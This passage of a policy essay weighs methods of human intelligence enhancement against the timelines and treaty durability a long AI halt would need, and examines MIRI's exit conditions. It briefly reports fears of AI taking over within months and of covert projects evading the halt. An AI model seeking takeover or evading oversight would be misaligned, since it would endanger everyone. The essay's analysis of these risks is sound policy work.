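Even a million new connections might not be enough. More than 200 million fibres already join the two halves of the brain, so a million more would add about half a percent. New connections would probably matter most between areas that have hardly any now, and Benson-Tilsen suggests that tens of thousands might be enough there. For example, he suggests sending signals from the areas used for abstract thought to the visual cortex, so that a person could "see" patterns in their own thinking.

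Today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Researchers call the number of neurons killed for each one recorded the butcher number. Benson-Tilsen worries that millions of electrodes might destroy 0.1 percent of the neurons in the cortex. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so a million electrodes would have to kill 16 each to do that much damage. The amount of damage therefore seems less alarming than its location, because surgeons would put the electrodes in the areas the patient most needs.

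Neuralink may have a gentler method. On 17 November 2026 it received a patent on an interface that would use living neurons instead of threads, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body, and surgeons would lay them on the surface of the cortex. The neurons would grow into the brain by themselves. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would stimulate them. Benson-Tilsen had asked for research on this kind of interface a few months earlier, but a patent doesn't show that the device works.

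The same equipment could link two people. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need only a hundredth as many connections, in which case the implants planned for 2028 could be enough. Two linked researchers might share half-formed ideas that neither could put into words. He isn't sure this would make them much better at hard problems than talking would.

The experiments so far are very simple. In *BrainNet* (2019), Linxing Jiang and colleagues had groups of three people play a game like Tetris without speaking. Two of them could see the whole screen and decided whether to rotate the falling block. Sensors on their scalps picked up each decision, and a magnetic pulse to the third player's brain produced a flash of light that meant "rotate". The groups handled the block correctly about 81 percent of the time, but each message was a single yes or no that took many seconds to send.

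Surgeons might instead add brain tissue. Xiaoning Han and colleagues (2013) put human glial cells, which support neurons, into the brains of newborn mice. As adults, the mice learned faster than ordinary mice in several tests. This is rare direct evidence that a transplant can improve a healthy brain, but mice have much more to gain from human cells than humans do, and these mice received the cells at birth rather than as adults. Benson-Tilsen imagines giving an adult more than 100 million new neurons. Biologists can't yet grow good enough neurons, and don't know whether an adult brain would make good use of them.

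### Drugs, stimulation and training

Cheaper methods, such as stimulants, are already in wide use, but their effects are small. A meta-analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled many experiments in which healthy adults took stimulants before mental tests. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale these would be gains of about 2 and 3 points, but the tests mostly measured memory and attention, and the effect wears off with the drug.

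Stimulants may also be least useful to the people who matter most to the enhancement-first position. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people a puzzle that involved packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On stimulants, people spent longer and moved more items around, but chose their moves less well. Those who did better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a stimulant.

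Results for electrical stimulation are no better. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of weak current through the scalp and found no reliable effect on thinking in healthy people. Other researchers disputed how they selected and combined the studies, but even a more generous reading doesn't suggest large gains.

Brain training mostly improves people's performance on the tasks they practise. Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) estimated that practising a demanding memory game raised scores on reasoning tests by about 0.24 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 IQ points. Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (2016) looked at a larger set of studies and found that the gain in reasoning almost disappeared when the comparison group had also done some kind of training, which suggests that effort and expectation had produced most of the gain.

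School works better. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education adds 1 to 5 IQ points. But an alignment researcher has usually already had about twenty years of education, and another year in their thirties would probably add much less than a year in childhood.

*FAQ: Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification?* argues that even a small gain in general intelligence is hard to establish, because better test scores may only reflect practice, mood or wakefulness. It also argues that anyone with good reason to think a method works could probably make its effect large. This second claim seems too optimistic. Removing lead from drinking water protects children's intelligence, for example, but the benefit is limited by how much lead the water contains.

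Some researchers hope to find more powerful drugs by studying how the brains of intelligent people differ from other brains. *Overview of (Some) Biotech-Based Adult Intelligence Amplification Approaches* (2025) describes samples of brain tissue in which the size and branching of neurons accounted for about a quarter of the differences in IQ. A drug that made an adult's neurons branch more might therefore help, or it might cause seizures or tumours. According to the overview, no robust estimates exist of how many IQ points any of its methods would add.

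### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation would start from a fully developed human mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into slices thinner than a thousandth of a millimetre, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace every neuron through the images and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Programmers would then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and run all the equations together. Slicing destroys the brain, so the first brains scanned would probably come from volunteers who had just died.

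Biologists have done the first two steps for a fruit fly. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues then used the map to simulate the brain, treating every neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, this activated neurons that make a fly extend its feeding tube. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the simulation's predictions. But the simulation can't learn, because its connections never change.

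The best map of a mammal's brain covers about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain. The MICrONS project recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the surrounding cubic millimetre of tissue. The map, published in 2025, contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Members of the project also trained an AI model that predicted well how the neurons would respond to new videos. The model learned from the recordings and doesn't simulate the wiring, so it imitates part of the mouse's vision but isn't a copy of its brain.

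Emulating a brain takes more than a wiring map. In 1986, biologists published one for a roundworm with only 302 neurons, and they still can't simulate everything the worm does. Benson-Tilsen says scientists understand fairly well what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about the processes that take more than five seconds. These slow processes change the strength of synapses and let a brain learn. Without them, an emulated researcher might hold a conversation but couldn't build on the previous day's work.

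Mapping is also expensive. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm to about $100 for a young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping a human brain for $10 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall to about 12 cents. This reduction could happen faster than the last one, because much of the cost is paying people to correct the software's mistakes, and AI is getting better at that work.

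Forecasts of when brain emulation will arrive are little more than guesses. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview thought he was too pessimistic, citing a prediction market that put the chance of emulation by 2039 at 48 percent. Someone replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything a year or more away.

### How emulation research could speed up AI

Soares once suggested that researchers could pursue emulation during a halt, but Benson-Tilsen now avoids it, mainly because he thinks it is dangerous. He would want someone to change his mind about that before he recommended funding an emulation project.

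He worries most about partial success. A team that worked out how the cortex learns, but not how to copy a particular person, could use the discovery to build a new kind of AI. Bostrom raised the same concern in *Superintelligence*, where he called such systems neuromorphic. They might be as capable as a human mind without having human motives.

AI companies have made a lot of progress without brain maps, so they may not need them. But people still need far less data to learn. A child masters a language after hearing perhaps 100 million words, while language models train on trillions. If neuroscientists discovered how children do this, developers might need much less computing power to build a superintelligence, and a halt that relied on counting chips would be harder to enforce.

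Unfortunately, the knowledge that emulation lacks would also help AI developers. They could find out little about how brains learn from a wiring map alone. They could find out much more from the slow processes involved in learning, which scientists must understand before they can emulate a researcher. Supporters of a halt could let scientists map brains freely and restrict research on learning, but then nobody could turn the maps into working emulations.

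Emulations might also have the wrong motives. The parts of the brain beneath the cortex, which are heavily involved in wants and feelings, contain a greater variety of cells and would be harder to model. Programmers might therefore reproduce a person's reasoning before they could reproduce the person's kindness. They would probably fill the gaps by trial and error until the emulation performed well, which is similar to how developers train AI systems now.

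### The methods compared

| Method | Size of gain | Best evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing in adults | 30 to 45 IQ points at the very most, perhaps almost none | One mutation corrected in the brains of newborn mice | Reaching enough brain cells, and variants that act only during development |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Restores communication, with no known gain in intelligence | More than 30 Neuralink participants, some above 10 bits per second | Nobody knows what computation would improve thinking |
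| Links within or between brains | Unknown | Three people sharing yes-or-no messages | Far too few connections, and damage from electrodes |
| Transplanted brain cells | Unknown | Faster learning in mice given human glial cells at birth | Growing good neurons and getting an adult brain to use them |
| Stimulant drugs | Equivalent to about 2 or 3 IQ points on tests of memory and attention | Meta-analysis of controlled experiments | Temporary, and may not help the most able |
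| Electrical stimulation and brain training | Close to zero | Meta-analyses | Little or no effect on general reasoning |
| Brain emulation | No clear limit if it worked | Simulation of a fly's brain that can't learn | Slow processes in neurons, cost, and the danger of speeding up AI |

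## How many years the plan needs, and how many it would have

Most of the time in the enhancement-first plan would be spent waiting for children to grow up. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion, researchers could have a powerful method of inherited enhancement ready in 5 to 10 years. He imagines them combining eggs grown from stem cells with repeated editing or chromosome selection, in a small country with good laboratories and a relaxed government, perhaps Singapore or Costa Rica. The first child would be born about a year later and would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow a further "years or decades" for a large number of such researchers to work on alignment.

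### Adding up the years

The short case in the table uses the lowest of these figures and allows ten years for alignment, while the long case uses the highest and allows thirty. Both start at the end of 2026 and assume that funding arrives immediately, some country permits the work, the method works on the first children, and enough of those children choose to work on alignment.

One sceptical commenter on Benson-Tilsen's work expected it to take two generations before parents had children with gains of even 20 or 30 IQ points, because doctors would first have to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health. He estimated about 50 years, but called this a wild guess.

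The figures for adult methods and emulation are even rougher. The table is based on an assumed 10 to 30 years of research and trials for adult methods, and either 13 or 50 years for emulation. The 13-year figure matches the near-even odds that a prediction market gave for 2039. Another assumption is that emulated researchers would think ten times as fast as people.

| Route | Research | Birth and growing up | Alignment work | Total | Finished in |
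|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited, short case | 5 | 21 | 10 | 36 years | 2062 |
| Inherited, long case | 10 | 26 | 30 | 66 years | 2092 |
| Two generations, short | 5 | 42 | 10 | 57 years | 2083 |
| Two generations, long | 10 | 52 | 30 | 92 years | 2118 |
| Adults | 10 to 30 | 0 | 10 to 30 | 20 to 60 years | 2046 to 2086 |
| Emulation | 13 to 50 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 14 to 53 years | 2040 to 2079 |

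Benson-Tilsen thinks 15 to 20 years might be enough for growing up, since von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. That would take five years off each inherited case. But the judgement that Yudkowsky and Soares want from enhanced researchers may take longer to develop than the ability to prove theorems.

Other adjustments lengthen the timeline. Visscher and colleagues thought the biology of heritable editing might take about thirty years, which would extend the long case to 86 years. The programme would also need time to grow. The earlier estimate was that producing 100 eminent alignment researchers would require more than 8,000 enhanced children. If clinics began with 100 births and doubled the number every year, the total would pass 8,000 in the seventh year, so the last of the group would grow up six years after the first.

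### AI at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long the tasks that AI can do would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. Most of the tasks involve software, and AI may be further behind in other work.

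If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold every year. If that continued, models would manage tasks of about 270 hours by late 2027 and 2,700 hours by late 2028, which is more than a year of full-time work. The trend could end well before then. But in the short case, biologists would not even have a method ready until the end of 2031.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026). The term means an AI so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

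The forecasters' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model.

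Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasts also change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers more than a year earlier, after only three months of new evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will soon automate AI research but is less sure that an explosion of progress will follow, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments.

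*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants a pause.

The enhancement-first plan needs a halt even if these forecasts are badly wrong. The commenter who expected two generations thought superintelligence was between 6 and 30 years away, and even 30 years is six fewer than the plan needs in the short case. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as the scenario *AI 2040* supposes, governments would have to hold it back for 32 years in the short case and 62 in the long one.

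Benson-Tilsen replies that starting sooner still helps, because nobody knows when superintelligence will come. If there were a 2 percent chance of it arriving between 2062 and 2072, finishing in 2062 instead of 2072 would add two percentage points to the chance that enhanced people are ready first. That gain is a reason for a philanthropist to fund the research, but a government couldn't rely on it to keep people safe.

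The halt would also have to begin soon. If a company trains a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the system itself. Inspectors would then have to find every copy, and people who knew the recipe could build another at any time in the next 36 years. A halt that began before anyone had built such a system would only have to stop people from discovering how to build one.

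### How long agreements last

MIRI says its proposed agreement would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". An agreement lasting 36 years would span nine American presidential terms, and the president could withdraw during any of them. Five well-known arms treaties show how long governments have kept similar promises.

| Treaty | In force | Years so far | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
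| Antarctic Treaty, which bars military bases there | Since 1961 | 65 | It has held |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | 56 | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | 51 | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 to 2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew |
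| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 to 2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |

Agreements can last for half a century, and the nuclear treaty has probably kept many countries from building bombs. But the two agreements that ended did not last as long as the short case requires, and two of the three that survive have had serious failures. The world survived those failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive one country secretly building a superintelligence. A halt would therefore need a better record than the nuclear treaty's. The Antarctic Treaty has such a record, but it was probably easier to keep, because no country expected a base in Antarctica to win it a war.

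Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's designers give the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk stayed the same in later decades, the agreement would have about a 10 percent chance of lasting 36 years without serious impairment and a 1 percent chance of lasting 66. For the agreement to have an even chance of lasting 36 years, the yearly risk of failure would have to fall from about 6 percent to below 2 percent.

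A full halt might be less likely to break down than Plan A's more limited agreement, because inspectors would only have to check that nobody was training powerful systems. The risk of a breakdown might also fall once officials had spent a decade making the agreement work. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, has nevertheless found that agreements of this sort often break down in war games, exercises in which people play the governments involved. Players don't have to live with the consequences of a broken treaty, so they may be quicker to break one than real leaders.

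Negotiators could make leaving the deal less attractive. 80,000 Hours describes a proposal by Kokotajlo to make new computing power easy to destroy if the deal fails. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or both could build in third countries, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Under a full halt, governments could do the same with the chips they already had.

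Secret projects are another danger. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that no government would find it worth trying. One reader objected that China might gain from such a deal even if its secret project failed, since the deal would slow America down. The risk also grows with time. If somebody tried once a decade, with a 10 percent chance each time, the chance of at least one success over four decades would be about one in three.

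Even if every government kept its word, training would require less computing power over time. MIRI's draft would let people run up to 16 advanced chips without monitoring. A reader calculated that such a cluster would take almost 2,000 years to repeat the largest training run of 2025, and one of the draft's authors replied that a more efficient number format would roughly halve this. The cluster could do it in one year if training became about 1,000 times as efficient, which means doubling its efficiency ten times. That would take ten years if efficiency doubled every year. To delay it for 36 years, inspectors would have to slow the doubling to once every 3.6 years.

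The training runs of 2025 didn't produce a superintelligence, so a hobbyist who repeated one would not end the halt. But it would be a bad sign, and governments would probably have to lower the limit on chips repeatedly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that if hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. The world would also have had no practice living with weaker systems.

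### Which steps AI could shorten

During a halt, narrow AI could help biologists work out which genetic variants affect the brain, design more accurate gene editors, and plan experiments. If it made the research ten times as fast, the short case would fall from 36 years to 31.5 and the long case from 66 to 57. That saves only about an eighth of the time, because research is a small part of the total.

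Even within the research, some steps would be hard to speed up. Human eggs take months to mature, however well scientists understand them. Safety tests in monkeys would take years, since a macaque needs about four years to become fertile. Nobody can find out whether an edited child will be healthy at 15 until the child reaches that age. Better predictions might persuade regulators to skip some of the waiting, but the commenter who wanted to watch a whole generation grow up would rightly ask what the predictions were based on.

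AI would help adult methods much more, because they don't involve waiting for children to grow up. If research went ten times as fast, the shortest adult case would fall from 20 years to 11 and the longest from 60 to 33. Bostrom notes that new medicines would still have to pass long clinical trials, so the real saving would be smaller. AI would also make it cheaper to map brains for emulation. Anyone who expects a lot from AI in biology therefore has a reason to spend more on methods for adults.

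The halt would limit this help. A general system that could run a biology laboratory by itself could probably do a lot of AI research too, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares have narrower systems in mind. If governments froze AI at its December 2026 level, biologists would still have some very capable assistants, but so would anyone secretly trying to build a superintelligence.

### The people who would die waiting

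About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, 2.2 billion people would die in the short case and 4.1 billion in the long one. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could save most of these people by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His calculation considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If medicine permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching a superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it now would increase people's life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

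This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety improves. If people launch after *t* years, with a risk *p* of killing everyone, the average person now alive can expect

years of life = 40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p*)

The first part of the formula counts the years people live during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by what the survivors can expect from the launch. The next table applies the formula to the plans. The risk for Plan A is Kokotajlo's estimate of 15 percent, with his "total catastrophe" taken to mean the death of everyone. The table also relies on the generous assumption that enhanced people would remove the risk entirely.

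| Plan | Wait | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 50% | 700 |
| Launch now | 0 | 90% | 140 |
| Plan A | 14 years | 15% | 850 |
| Enhancement, short case | 36 years | 0% | 593 |
| Enhancement, long case | 66 years | 0% | 301 |

By this measure, the short case is better than launching now if the risk of launching now is above 58 percent, and the long case is better if that risk is above 78 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk higher than both figures, so they could accept Bostrom's way of counting and still want to wait. They would reject the figure for Plan A, since they expect Plan A to fail.

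The formula overstates how many people would die during the wait, though. It assumes that 2.5 percent of the people now alive die every year, more than three times the rate implied by 170,000 deaths a day. If instead 11 percent of them die by 2040 and 30 percent by 2062, the short case gives about 1,010 years of life and Plan A about 1,070, which is a small difference. The short case would also be better than launching now if the risk of launching now were above about 28 percent. These comparisons assume that the halt holds, and the odds of that matter more than a few percentage points of risk.

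In his more detailed models, Bostrom usually favours a pause of months or a few years, beginning once developers have a system that is nearly ready to launch. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the system itself. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is almost the reverse of the enhancement-first position, which would stop AI long before developers had such a system. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a system of that strength would already be too dangerous to study, safety research would not speed up as Bostrom expects.

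The paper's critics mostly object to what it leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom points out that the paper ignores future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work had put first. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and future people count. On that view, the loss from a 36-year delay is tiny compared with the benefit of a safer launch.

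Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would risk their lives for a chance of living to 1,000, and thinks nobody should build a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of humanity. Bostrom models people who dislike gambling with their lives, and even they mostly prefer fairly short waits. But he doesn't discuss consent, and whether a gamble is good for people is a separate question from who may take it for them.

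In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expected people to quote the paper in support of rushing, even though it says it recommends no particular policy. A defender answered that the interests of people now alive could be one of several views represented in a "moral parliament". That seems fair. A supporter of a long halt shouldn't ignore two billion deaths, and the old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting.

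Waiting has dangers for future generations too. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay allows more time for other catastrophes, such as engineered diseases, that a superintelligence might have prevented. If those catastrophes had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, the total risk would be about 4 percent over 36 years and 6 percent over 66. At 0.5 percent a year, it would be about 16 and 28 percent. A halt would still be worth it for anyone who thinks an early superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but not for someone who puts that risk at 5 percent.

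Progress in medicine could make a long halt much easier to justify. Bostrom imagines a treatment, available in five years, that would slow ageing by 90 percent. Most people now alive could then expect to survive a 50-year wait, and their risk of dying during it would be lower than their current risk over ten years. Supporters of a halt therefore have a good reason to spend at least as much on research into ageing as on enhancement.

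## Does the condition mean "not yet" or "never"?

A halt that lasts for decades will outlive many of the people who promised to end it. What matters then is whether they left their successors a way to do so. Someone who says that people should build superintelligence later, and means it, ought to pass five tests:

1. They say that superintelligence should exist one day.
2. They name a condition for ending the halt that other people can check.
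3. There is a feasible way to meet that condition.
4. They say who may lift the halt.
5. They work to bring the condition about.

People can sincerely want superintelligence and still fail some of these tests. If they name no checkable condition for building it, they are asking for a halt that could last forever.

### What MIRI has said about building it one day

Yudkowsky and Soares clearly want superintelligence to be built eventually. On their book's website, they say they would "consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds", and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They advise people who fear dying before superintelligence arrives to have their brains preserved, so that doctors can revive them once medicine has advanced far enough. This advice suggests that they don't want technology to stop where it is.

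MIRI's 2024 strategy documents make similar points in footnotes. In January, Malo Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed artificial superintelligence. In May, Duleba wrote that MIRI wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems, "but only once we know how to do so safely". Truthdig quotes the May footnote to support Torres's charge that Yudkowsky and Soares conceal their aims.

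The website and Bourgon's footnote are worded differently, which could matter later. Enhanced people would arguably count as "smarter-than-human minds", so the hope on the website could come true without anyone building a smarter-than-human machine. Bourgon's footnote is about artificial superintelligence, which doesn't include enhanced people.

### How anyone would know that the time had come

According to Bourgon, MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity's knowledge and "justified confidence" have "drastically changed", and until developers can keep these systems away from malicious or careless people. Bourgon admitted that regulators might find it hard to tell when that had happened. One reader of the document suggested that alignment research might appear to make progress in the next few years without really doing so, and that most people wouldn't be able to tell the difference.

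Soares suggested pursuing emulation or enhancement partly to address this problem, because success would be easier to recognise. This argument is fairly convincing for emulation, since colleagues of an emulated researcher could soon tell whether the copy thought and worked like the original. It is much less convincing for the kind of judgement that Yudkowsky and Soares want from enhanced people.

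Yudkowsky and Soares give no threshold for when enhanced researchers would be ready. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask for people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein, and Yudkowsky has said that any group that still needs his hints should "wait and augment harder". That test can show only that a group is not ready, because researchers who never ask for a hint might be either wise enough to do without one or overconfident.

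Yudkowsky also would not accept more time as a substitute for enhancement. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years to work on alignment would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone. So his "not yet" would become "never" if enhancement turned out to be impossible and no other method improved people's judgement enough.

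Governments could make the condition more precise by scoring the researchers' predictions in other fields. Suppose a team confidently predicted that 300 projects would work, and all 300 did. If the projects were independent and equally hard, statisticians could be 95 percent confident that the team's failure rate was below 1 percent. The record wouldn't prove that the team could judge a superintelligence equally well, but it would give governments an estimate to debate.

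Yudkowsky and Soares have good reasons not to name an IQ score, because IQ leaves out much of what they are looking for and candidates could train for the test. But they haven't proposed a standard of conduct either, so they only partly meet this criterion.

### The exit from MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team has thought about the end of the halt in more detail. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 includes a possible six-stage timetable, in which the fifth stage is "Solving for ASI" and the last is "Safe implementation of superintelligence". The *Summary* of the draft describes the halt as a way to gain time for research into how to design superhuman minds safely.

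Article I of the draft agreement bars member countries from developing superintelligence "by any means". The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition depends on the system's capabilities, not its goals, so even a perfectly kind superintelligence would be illegal. Governments would have to amend the agreement before they could lawfully build one.

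MIRI gives the power to amend the agreement, and so to lift the halt, to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and must be unanimous. A technical body can propose new limits on the computing power used in training, but either country can veto them. Every three years, all the members hold a conference to review how the agreement is working. The Council must consider amendments that other countries recommend, but need not adopt them.

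The rule makes it much harder to end the halt than to continue it. Suppose that at each review, each of the Council's two governments has an even chance of wanting to build superintelligence, whatever the other wants. Both would agree to go ahead a quarter of the time. With five members, all would agree about 3 percent of the time. The rule protects people from a hasty launch, but it also lets one government prolong the halt for its own reasons, such as fear that a rival would build superintelligence first.

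A country can't get around a veto by withdrawing from the agreement. It may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during that year it must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, other countries could still respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes.

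MIRI's team suggests what governments might require before they lift the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and stop the technology from spreading.
- A cautious project, monitored by the whole world, is ready to do the work.

World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and instability between countries. Each of these demands is reasonable, but each one lowers the chance that all of them will be met. If each of the seven conditions had an 80 percent chance of being met within 50 years, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 21 percent chance of meeting them all. A government that wanted to prevent superintelligence permanently could keep proposing sensible conditions without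 ever stating that goal.

Public support isn't on the list, though the October 2025 statement requires it. Two governments could therefore end the halt while most people still opposed superintelligence.

### Where enhancement fits in

Enhancement isn't on the list either, nor in the six stages, although Soares and Bourgon both commented on earlier versions of the draft. Leaving it out makes sense for a campaign that includes opponents of enhancement. But MIRI's best-known thinkers have in mind a different way of ending the halt from the one in its draft agreement.

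Under the draft, ordinary researchers could end the halt by building a good record and agreeing on a method. Yudkowsky expects such agreement to be wrong. If he is right, a Council that followed the draft's conditions might lift the halt after a hundred years and get everyone killed. He would have to persuade the Council to add enhancement to its conditions, or oppose lifting the halt even after the Council was satisfied.

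The draft would help some kinds of enhancement and might hinder others. It permits AI research for drug discovery and medical diagnosis, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for medical technology. Biologists working on genes could benefit from both. But the notes on restricted research list connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, as a field governments might need to restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The agreement could therefore block emulation, the method Soares once suggested, because it depends on such maps.

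### Is there an exit plan at all?

When MIRI presented the draft on LessWrong, Thomas Larsen thought it had no good exit plan because it would slow down the safety research that any exit depends on. A supporter replied that the international body could judge "safety cases", which are detailed arguments that a particular system is safe, once researchers began to produce credible ones. The supporter said that trying to be more specific now seemed "pretty fake" and preferred to leave the decision to people who know more. The supporter also doubted that Plan A, Larsen's own proposal, had any more of an exit plan.

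The reply is mostly right. The founders of a central bank say who will set interest rates and for what purpose, without choosing the rates for the next hundred years. MIRI's draft does the same, though loosely. Plan A also relies on officials to judge whether stronger systems are safe, so its exit condition is no easier to check than the draft's.

Larsen's worry about research is harder to answer. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations. Otherwise, alignment researchers would have to build their track record largely on systems that were already behind the best in 2025. Yudkowsky thinks success with weak systems reveals little about strong ones, so that record might not persuade him. If he is right, the draft would still allow the ban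 to end, but people could end it safely only with the help of enhanced human intelligence, which the draft never mentions.

### Who is working to bring the condition about

In the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone working on gene editing said it would be unfortunate to get a pause if nobody had a "game plan" for using it, but still thought the most likely way to solve alignment was for smart people to work on it now.

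MIRI's contribution to such a plan is small. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a form where Yudkowsky and Soares invite responses from scientists, funders, "skilled generalists", and officials who want regulations that encourage innovation. They say they are not experts in the biology but might be able to introduce people to one another. This is real help, and offering it would make little sense if they secretly wanted a permanent halt. But MIRI puts far more effort into starting a halt than into the research that would let it end.

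Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote the overview of methods that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. It begins by asking very rich readers to fund projects that would make "supergenius humans on demand happen faster". In April 2026 he published *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see*, which invites researchers to contact him about funding for work on topics ranging from chromosome engineering to ethics and policy.

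He is less clear about how a halt would end. His target for enhancement is seven standard deviations above the mean, but he hasn't made reaching it a condition for building superintelligence. His argument also doesn't require anyone to build it, since he expects human geniuses to provide much of what people hope to get from AI.

The table applies the five tests to his position, MIRI's and two others. "Bioconservative signatories" are the opponents of transhumanism who signed one or both of the joint texts against superintelligence.

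| Test | MIRI | Benson-Tilsen | Supporters of merger | Bioconservative signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants superintelligence one day | Yes | Not essential to his case | Yes, with people as part of it | Often no |
| Checkable condition | Partly | A target for enhancement only | A time limit, in Buterin's plan | Partly: scientific consensus and public support |
| Feasible route | Uncertain, and decades long | Uncertain, and decades long | Doubtful without a long halt | Only if ordinary researchers or AI can solve alignment |
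| Says who may lift the halt | The United States and China | No | Three international bodies, in Buterin's plan | No |
| Works towards the condition | A little | Yes | Some build implants | Some work against it |

Most supporters of merging humans with AI want to start now and go step by step, without a halt, so neither "not yet" nor "never" describes them well. Vitalik Buterin's emergency pause has the clearest end point, a year or two after it starts. But a date is a poor measure of safety, since it arrives whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

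### Accepting a condition while banning its fulfilment

Two senators could sign the October 2025 statement, with its conditions of scientific consensus and public support, and then both vote for a worldwide ban on human enhancement.

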